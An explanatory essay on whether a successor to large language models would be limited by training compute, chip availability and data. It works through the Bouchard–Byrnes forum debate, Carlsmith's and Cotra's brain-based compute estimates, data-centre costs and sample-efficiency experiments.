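# If today's AI methods stall: how data, compute and tuning would limit a successor

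## What it would mean for today's AI methods to stall and be replaced

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use software. Researchers disagree about whether this approach can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out across all domains as people can. Those who think it can't reach AGI usually expect a successor paradigm, a kind of AI that learns differently enough that trends seen in LLMs may not apply to it. Like LLMs, a successor would need computing power, data, well-chosen settings, software, chips and room for experiments. The LLM industry has already built up large amounts of some of these, and how fast a successor advanced would depend partly on how much of this it could use. Current methods have not stalled as of December 2026,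 so the scenario is hypothetical.

In October 2025, two writers who both doubt that LLMs lead to AGI argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about how soon a successor to LLMs could produce it. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, accepted that a new paradigm would eventually come but thought that, even if someone found it soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, thought seven years quite possible. He argued that compute, programming tools and people who know how to spread a computation over many chips were all scarce in 2018 and are plentiful now. A commenter writing as titotal replied that engineers had presumably tuned much of this to generative AI, and that a new method would probably bring its own bottlenecks. Byrnes granted that only some of the tools would carry over.

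When pressed to justify his confidence, Bouchard called it an intuition from watching the field. Byrnes said he would start nearer to even odds on seven years, and described his own evidence as only suggestive. The exchange ended with two readings of AI history and no estimate of how much any particular obstacle would hold back a successor.

Much of it turns on the word "bottleneck", which a simple test can pin down: would more of this input, with nothing else changed, speed things up? Suppose a small team needs 100 experiments to make a new learning method work. Each experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a day, and the researchers can design and interpret four experiments a day. The team's pace is then the smaller of two numbers:

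experiments per day = min(chips ÷ 1,000, 4)

With 1,000 chips, the work takes 100 days. Chips are the bottleneck, since 4,000 would cut the time to 25 days. With 8,000 chips it still takes 25 days, because the researchers are now the bottleneck and half the chips are idle. Real inputs are less rigid, since researchers who are short of chips can spend time reducing the compute each run needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question how far developers can trade more compute against better algorithms. Still, the example shows why Byrnes and titotal could both be right. More compute would have brought LLMs sooner in 2018, but a successor that starts with plenty of compute may immediately be limited by something else.

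### Training, scaling and takeoff

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to the AI news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In a training run, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For an LLM learning from text, the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times, and the weights stay fixed after the run ends.

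Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, so 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days would supply about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Actual programs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. Before the run starts, someone also has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, the network never settles, and if it is too low, the run wastes most of its compute.

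A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that predicts how error falls as training grows. A common form is

E = E<sub>0</sub> + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

where E is the prediction error, C the training compute, E<sub>0</sub> a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Take α = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. The formula makes large investments predictable, which is a good part of why companies make them. A successor would begin without one, and its developers would have to fit a new curve from scratch.

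Takeoff speed is how quickly AI passes from a stated starting level to a stated higher one. Estimates for a successor range from weeks to more than a decade, partly because people measure from different starting points. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, published a research plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade. Bouchard counted from the plan's publication, which gives twelve years or more. Byrnes replied that the period relevant to preparation starts much later, once the new systems visibly impress people, and he expects it to be far shorter. Both estimates could be correct, since they cover different periods.

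Sources also define the goal differently. Bouchard would call a system AGI only if it needed no more examples than a person does to learn something new. A panel survey discussed below defines the goal by job performance and cost, which a system could meet while learning very inefficiently.

### Three ways to fail

People who say that LLMs will "fail" may mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep producing gains from whether any such gains would ever amount to general intelligence. Failure could also mean that LLMs become too expensive.

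In the simplest kind of failure, AI models would stop improving. Their error might level off sooner than the scaling law predicts, or developers might run out of training data, which *From AGI to ASI* calls the data wall. Bouchard cited a median estimate by the research group Epoch AI that LLMs would exhaust their data in 2028. Developers can also generate data, but nobody knows how far that will extend the supply.

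Byrnes instead claims that LLMs will keep improving while certain abilities stay beyond them, chiefly building new concepts on top of other new concepts for months or years. He used to say that LLMs would plateau, but he dropped the word in early 2026 because it suggested that they would stop improving in every respect. He compares them to chess engines, which still get better at chess but which nobody expects to do anything else. Most of what an LLM knows is in its weights, which do not change in use, so new ideas have to fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text it can work with at one time. Humanity built up science over thousands of years with no outside teacher, and Byrnes doubts that millions of LLMs sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore could do the same.

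The obvious fix is to train the models on the best conclusions from their own work. Byrnes expects this to put mistakes into the weights, which would then lead to more mistakes. A critic replied that the outcome might be quite different if the models first checked their work against experiments and with human reviewers. The dispute is unresolved, and if the fix works, there may be no need for a successor.

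Or the gains might cost more than anyone will pay. *From AGI to ASI* raises the question of when scaling becomes "economically unviable". As the arithmetic above shows, each equal step of improvement multiplies the cost, so a method can keep producing gains long after they stop being worth the money.

These cases would leave a successor in different positions. If gains stopped because text ran out, much computing capacity would be free, and a successor that did not depend on text would be well placed to use it. If LLMs kept improving but lacked some abilities, they would still earn money and help with research, but they would also compete with the successor for chips and staff. If cost ended the expansion, the chips already built would remain, but investors who had just lost money on one approach might be slow to fund the next.

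### How much a successor would inherit

A stall in plain text prediction would not by itself mean that LLMs had failed, let alone deep learning, the wider practice of training networks with many layers. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) sorts the constructive proposals into three camps. The first expects current architectures to suffice with more compute, data and refinement. The second keeps the same networks and adds longer reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Only the third, the world-model camp, wants to replace the foundation, with systems that learn how their surroundings behave and can simulate the results of an action. The paper itself proposes keeping the LLM as a store of patterns and building a coordinating layer over it.

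Most of the rival programmes still use deep learning. LeCun's design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts changes in that summary, whereas an LLM predicts the raw text. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, wants a network to learn from its own experience without imitating human data. Transformer notes that both approaches still rely on large layered networks. Yuan Cao of the start-up Unreasonable Labs departs further from current methods by combining language models with symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts according to rules.

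Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, puts these differences into a family tree. The trunk runs from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010 to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017. Training on human feedback follows in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024. Any two of today's chatbots share a recent ancestor. Alexander has LeCun branching off after deep learning but before the transformer, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something from outside it.

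A new method would inherit more from today's AI the later it branched off. One that branched off after 2024 could reuse nearly everything, including text collections and the techniques for turning a text predictor into an assistant. One that branched off between 2010 and 2017 would keep the chips, the software for adjusting weights and the engineers who know how to train large networks, but it would need its own data and settings. A method that did not derive from neural networks could count on little beyond general-purpose computing, money and people. Alexander infers from this that a successor could develop quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and since that scaling has now happened, a laboratory willing to bet on a new idea could give it a vast amount of compute almost at once. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly describes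 a return to the age of research, "just with big computers".

Ancestry, however, is only a rough guide to what a successor could reuse. World models branch off from LLMs fairly late, but they cannot rely on the text used to train LLMs. They need material such as first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so hard to find that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry. Other inputs carry over regardless of ancestry, since the tools for renting and managing remote computers will run almost any program, so each input has to be examined separately.

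### The position in December 2026

Current methods are still improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes with 80% success, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and that on May 8 METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert in the institute's survey had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is strong evidence that gains have not stopped. It is much weaker evidence about the abilities Byrnes has in mind, since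 software tasks of a few hours hardly require years of developing new concepts.

The other side often quotes surveys of researchers. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) describes a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that drew on answers from 475 researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025; *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The *Shortform* adds that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% were from companies. The survey result supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. The question covered all current approaches, so it does not separate doubts about LLMs from doubts about deep learning. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* added that a person can call something unlikely and still give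 it a 10% chance or more. The answers are also over a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field.

Newer surveys mostly ask when AGI will come, which is a different question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' forecasts were far more cautious than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026 the same panel considered a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if so. Those forecasts are compatible with either slow progress from LLMs or a successor. Demis Hassabis, who heads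 Google DeepMind, has directly addressed whether today's methods are enough, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

Some of the premises Bouchard relied on in 2025 are now out of date. One was that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, did not work and would not improve quickly; the METR results contradict that. Another was that unorthodox research could not get funding. By the middle of 2026, LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had each raised a billion dollars or more, according to Transformer. But investors were backing famous researchers, and an unknown one with a strange idea may be no better off than before. Unreasonable Labs, whose work is further from mainstream methods, raised $13.5 million.

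Bouchard's point that machines learn slowly has held up better. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's robotaxi software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Bouchard also suggested that an AGI might need as much computation as a human brain, often put at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, and that most researchers with unproven ideas could never get access to machines that powerful. Byrnes thinks the brain uses much less compute than today's LLMs.

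## How much computing power a successor would need for training

The human brain is the only system known to have general intelligence, so most estimates of the computing power a successor would need begin with it. They multiply the brain's estimated computing speed by the time a person takes to grow up. The results range from an amount a small research group could buy to far more than any company has ever used.

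### From the brain's speed to a lifetime of training

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough. The method he relies on most counts signals. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is

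10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%. He described the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus.

To turn a speed into training compute, treat growing up as one long training run. A person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, so

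10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The low end of Carlsmith's range gives a total of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the high end gives 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. His unlikely case of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second would give 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. The choice of age matters much less than the brain's speed, because stopping at 20 years lowers each total by only about a third, while the speed is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

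The calculation assumes that developers have an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does, and Carlsmith explicitly sets aside how hard it would be to create one. He also assumes that the hardware has enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to avoid holding up the computation.

Multiplying the brain's speed by a human lifetime assumes that a successor would learn as efficiently as a person. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, so training would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at a ratio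 of 20 and about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP at a ratio of 300 million. Whether a successor learns like a person or like an LLM therefore matters far more than the exact speed of the brain. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap beyond the fact that the algorithms differ.

### The lifetime anchor and the accuracy of the report behind it

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used figures of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, one with enough economic impact to raise world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her six biological anchors are quantities from nature that serve as starting guesses. One of them, the lifetime anchor, is the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP above.

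Cotra did not expect developers to match the brain's efficiency, so she set the median for this anchor about 1,000 times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup>. One reason was that the models of 2020 needed far more experience than a person gets. A comparison of technology with nature also suggested that human-made artefacts cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. Babies may also start with some grasp of faces, objects and language that developers would have to supply. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

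Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She gave 65% to scaled-up versions of existing neural networks, with medians between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. She doubted the lifetime anchor largely because no company had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra argued that if that amount or a few thousand times more were enough for a transformative model, some rich company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and discounted figures up to 10<sup>27</sup>, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

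This argument is much weaker for a successor. Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020, which companies could have tried at any scale they could afford. They can't do that with a method that hasn't been invented. Companies have since trained models with well above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but those runs test the range only for LLMs and their relatives. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas seldom go undiscovered for long, but notes exceptions such as wheels on suitcases.

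The report's main forecast, a median date in the 2050s, now looks much too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error largely to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Together with growth in computing power, that made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task, and had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043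 to 2030.

None of this confirms or refutes the lifetime anchor. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changed the forecast. The episode does show how quickly an estimate based on current algorithms can go out of date. A successor's efficiency might improve faster or slower than that of LLMs, and there is no data yet to show which.

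### One gaming card or a large cluster

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes goes well below the lifetime anchor. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He also says that training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. His reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. From that figure one can work back to the brain:

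2 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second

This figure is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, at twice the lowest value and a fiftieth of the 10<sup>15</sup> he thought would probably be enough. The claim therefore holds only if the brain does relatively little computation and the successor learns about as efficiently as a person.

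Byrnes's figure is low partly because he thinks that 10<sup>14</sup> is the better count of synapses, that most of them pass on signals nearer 0.1 times a second than once, and that each signal takes about 1 FLOP. He also thinks that running the brain's learning algorithm directly on a chip would take less computation than simulating neurons. He illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful imitation of the console strained a 3-gigahertz PC, which ran a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations played the same games on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s. Byrnes thinks the saving for brains might be a factor of 100, but says he offers this number without justification. He settles on 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound, which would put a lifetime at no more than 10<sup>23</sup>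 FLOP.

Byrnes's single-card estimate does not quite fit the rest of the arithmetic. The card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, so it would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Byrnes says "many months", but ten months would supply only about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Training would have to be another ten times more efficient, perhaps through less precise arithmetic or by wasting less time than people do when growing up. His more practical version fits better. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Ten of them would finish in 23 days at full speed, or in about two months at 40% of their peak speed. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks.

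Memory requirements could increase the number of chips needed. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and computing hardware, estimates that about 1,000 graphics cards would be needed, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes disagrees, but he has raised his estimate of what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to as much as 100, which is more than one gaming card holds. He did so after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books.

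Byrnes's detailed estimate also describes a mature technology. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC would be enough to run an AGI, assuming three years of work on efficiency after the basic method became widely known. The first working version could need much more computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to find a crude form of the new method before the efficient one. The crude form might already be better than people at some tasks while being something like 1,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain, but anyone with a large cluster could still use it. He expects someone with a large cluster to train a system able to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence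 on a gaming card.

Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and that the crude version would take 1,000 times as much, or 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Using Byrnes's lower estimate for the brain with Greenblatt's multiplier would give 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as GPT-4's training run. That would take about 6,400 H100s three months at 40% utilisation. So even if the brain uses very little compute, training the first AGI could still take a lot.

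Byrnes replies that most experiments run on small clusters. A start-up or university group that found a better algorithm might improve it on the chips it already had before learning to spread it over thousands. He also expects the easy efficiency gains to come early, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months' work could shorten.

Neither of them derives the size of the efficiency gap, and LLMs are a poor guide to it because they have never come close to the brain's learning efficiency. Much depends on how promising the method looks at small scale. If a crude version improves steadily with more compute, anyone with a large cluster has a strong reason to try it there immediately, since renting a thousand times more chips is quicker than making an algorithm a thousand times better. If the method looks useless until it is nearly finished, as Byrnes expects, nobody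 with a large cluster will be interested, and the efficiency work will happen before anyone tries it at large scale.

### How the estimates compare with the runs of 2026

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but informal estimates put the largest runs of 2026 a little above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A company could do a larger run than its biggest so far, because much of its compute goes into experiments instead, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains.

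The capacity of a data centre is a better yardstick. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month, and expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to more than double that number by the end of 2026. Forty GPT-4-sized runs a month come to 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At that rate, training a successor would take the following times under each estimate.

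| Training run | FLOP | Time at 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | about 1 minute |
| Human lifetime, middle estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | about 1 hour |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 18 hours |
| Human lifetime, high estimate | 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 days |
| Crude first version (1,000 × 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>) | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 11 days |
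| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 19 days |
| Lifetime anchor, median | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 weeks |
| Crude first version, high brain estimate | 10<sup>29</sup> | 10 years |
| Scaled-up neural network, lowest median | 10<sup>31</sup> | about 1,000 years |

The times in the table cover only arithmetic. No real system could finish training in a minute, because many learning steps must happen in sequence, and a new method may use these chips inefficiently. But the table still shows at what scale training compute would limit a successor. One existing site could complete a run of up to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in weeks. For a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, developers would need either many such sites working together or years of further construction and better algorithms.

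In 2025 Greenblatt put the price of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. At that rate, roughly a third each year, it would be around $110,000 by now. But rents for older chips rose in 2026, so the price has not fallen as expected.

A rough updated estimate can start from the cost of building a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, or $1.14 an hour over an assumed working life of five years. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 13 cents an hour. At 40% utilisation, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP takes about 208,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $260,000, excluding the owner's profit.

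At this price, Greenblatt's crude first version would cost about $260 million, and a run at the lifetime anchor's median would cost nearly $900 million. The start-ups that have raised a billion dollars or more to pursue alternatives to LLMs could pay for the crude version, though it would use up much of their money. Unreasonable Labs, with $13.5 million, has far too little for either, but it could pay for about 50 runs using Greenblatt's estimate of the computing power in a human lifetime.

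### Whether spare computing power would be waiting

A compute overhang is computing capacity that already exists when a new method arrives and that developers can immediately use for it. With a large overhang, they could go from a promising small system to a huge one without waiting for more chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 for reaching AGI sooner because more chips would exist by a later date, which would make takeoff faster. Byrnes thinks it is too late for this argument to carry much weight, because the overhang is already enormous if one gaming PC can run an AGI.

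Alexander's argument that the scaling up has already happened also depends on an overhang. The chips exist, and the leading AI companies do not control all of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

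But existing chips may not be available. In 2026 demand for AI computing exceeded supply, and rents rose even for chips that were several years old. Rents would have fallen if chips had been idle. The shortage may also be slow to ease. In its 2026 posts, collected under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI raises the possibility of a "compute crunch" and expects no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

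Competition for computing power matters more for larger training runs. A successor that needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost under $1 million to train and would displace about an hour's work at one large site, so its developers could outbid other customers even in a very tight market. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would occupy the same site for five weeks, and the owner would give up whatever LLMs would have earned there in that time. Few owners would do that for an unproven method. A cheap successor could therefore use the overhang of existing hardware today, but an expensive one would need either an owner convinced of the method or a fall in demand.

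Existing chips would also matter after training. If doing the work of one brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which one H100 can supply, a site like New Carlisle could run about 700,000 copies of a human-level system. If it takes 10<sup>14</sup>, Byrnes's upper bound, the site could run seven million. Even a successor trained on ten chips could therefore quickly become a very large workforce, provided its developers could afford to rent the chips to run it.

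How much a stall would lower the price of computing power depends on the kind of stall. If LLMs kept improving but still lacked certain abilities, chips would stay expensive. If LLMs stopped improving, developers would have less reason to start huge training runs, but people would keep using existing models, so only part of the demand for chips would disappear. Prices would fall most if customers also decided that LLMs were not worth their cost.

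Rents could then fall a long way before owners took chips out of use. An owner who has already spent $50,000 on an H100's worth of computing cannot get the money back by switching it off, so any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep is worth taking. Based on the New Carlisle figures, the cost of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could fall from $260,000 to about $26,000 plus upkeep, roughly the price Greenblatt expected for 2030. The cost of his crude first version would fall from $260 million to $26 million plus upkeep, which many more start-ups could afford.

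The same fall in rents would stop most new building. Nobody would pay full price for a new chip if renting it out no longer covered that price, and manufacturers would put off new factories. If a successor arrived within two or three years, nearly all the existing chips would be available cheaply. After ten years, many of them would be broken or too expensive to run compared with newer designs, and the chip industry would have grown less than if rents had held up. A successor that needed 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be harder to train than if LLMs had kept succeeding, because it would depend on construction that had largely stopped.

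Cheap chips might also end up owned by fewer companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of them have large incomes from other businesses and could keep their data centres through a few bad years, while a company that depends on LLM revenue might have to sell. Alexander guesses that Google would buy its rivals' data centres at fire-sale prices, hire their researchers and carry on a little more slowly. The buyers would then decide who could attempt a very large training run, although they would also be keen to rent out their idle chips.

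Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. If he is right, no single group could keep a successor to itself. Even on less extreme estimates, more than a few groups could train one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If it could use that capacity as efficiently as Colossus 2, it could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> run in about 13 hours and Greenblatt's crude first version in five to six months.

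## What data a successor would learn from

A successor would also need something to learn from. People use "data bottleneck" for three different problems: too little suitable material exists, the learner needs too much of it, or new experience arrives too slowly. One formula connects them:

waiting time = (data needed − data in stock) ÷ rate of gathering more

Suppose a robot controller needs a million hours of practice, and recordings already cover 100,000 of them. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would add 24,000 hours a day and supply the rest in about five weeks. Ten robots would take about ten years. A controller with ten times the sample efficiency would reach the same skill with a tenth of the practice, so it could learn from the recordings alone.

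For LLMs, the pressing problem is the limited supply of text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. Whether a successor would have the same problem depends mostly on its sample efficiency.

### How much language a child hears

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 4 Scout on up to 40 trillion, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong. That is 75,000 to 200,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood. The ratio was about 2,500 for the earlier GPT-3, based on the 500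 billion tokens listed in Frank (2023). It grew partly because text was cheap, so developers had little reason to use less of it.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is unfair to compare how much data people and deep learning programs need to learn a task, because people bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or monsters. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under two for the original, and explored almost at random. Similar disguises made little difference to a learning program, which had never relied on such knowledge.

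Patel argues that evolution can't have supplied most of that knowledge because the genome is too small to hold it. Its 3 billion base pairs take up about 750 megabytes at two bits each, and most of them have nothing to do with the brain, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good learning rule, some drives and a rough wiring plan, but people must learn nearly all the detail after birth.

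Children learn through all their senses, which a count of words leaves out. By Yann LeCun's figures, extended to age 12, a child receives about 170 times as much visual data as an LLM receives in text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects this to about 15 times, using lower measured rates for the optic nerve and larger text collections. But Byrnes points out that sight provides over 99% of sensory data, and that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. Most of that data must therefore be unnecessary. The remaining experience may still matter a lot, since blind children also touch things, move about and learn what happens when they act.

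Brains are also bigger. They have about 150 trillion synapses, compared with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in one of the largest LLMs, and larger networks need less data to reach the same error. Patel calculates how far this could go from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

E = E<sub>0</sub> + A × N<sup>−α</sup> + B × D<sup>−β</sup>

When developers divide their compute well, the last two terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large network would eliminate the first of these, so the data term could double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.3, D could then fall by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.3</sup>, or about 10. That is far less than 75,000, but the formula describes only networks that learn as today's LLMs do.

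The same dispute arises over driving. Patel says a teenager needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less experience to learn to drive than self-driving cars do, even if all 16 years of life count as training. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At an assumed 25 miles an hour, the 10 billion miles driven by Tesla's customers would take 4,300 times that long, but Waymo's 200 million miles on real roads would take only 86 times that long. Cars also have small computers. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the network to roughly a thousandth of the brain's size or less.

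Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life counts, but says that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it instead of Waymo's approach. The post's reply gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that test, and the network would not fit in a car.

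### Experiments with limited text

Kim and colleagues tested how much compute can make up for missing data. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about as many words as a person encounters while growing up, but set no limit on compute. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the network. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that up to four passes over the text are nearly as good as fresh text. With too many passes, the network memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new text.

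The team prevented this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one. Error then fell steadily as the network grew, following

error = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N<sup>1.02</sup>

with N in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large network would stop at 3.43. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions lowered that limit to 3.34, and to 3.27 after the team adjusted the settings. With many large networks together, they estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. They could also train one small network to copy a group of eight and keep 83% of the benefit, so the final model need not be expensive to run.

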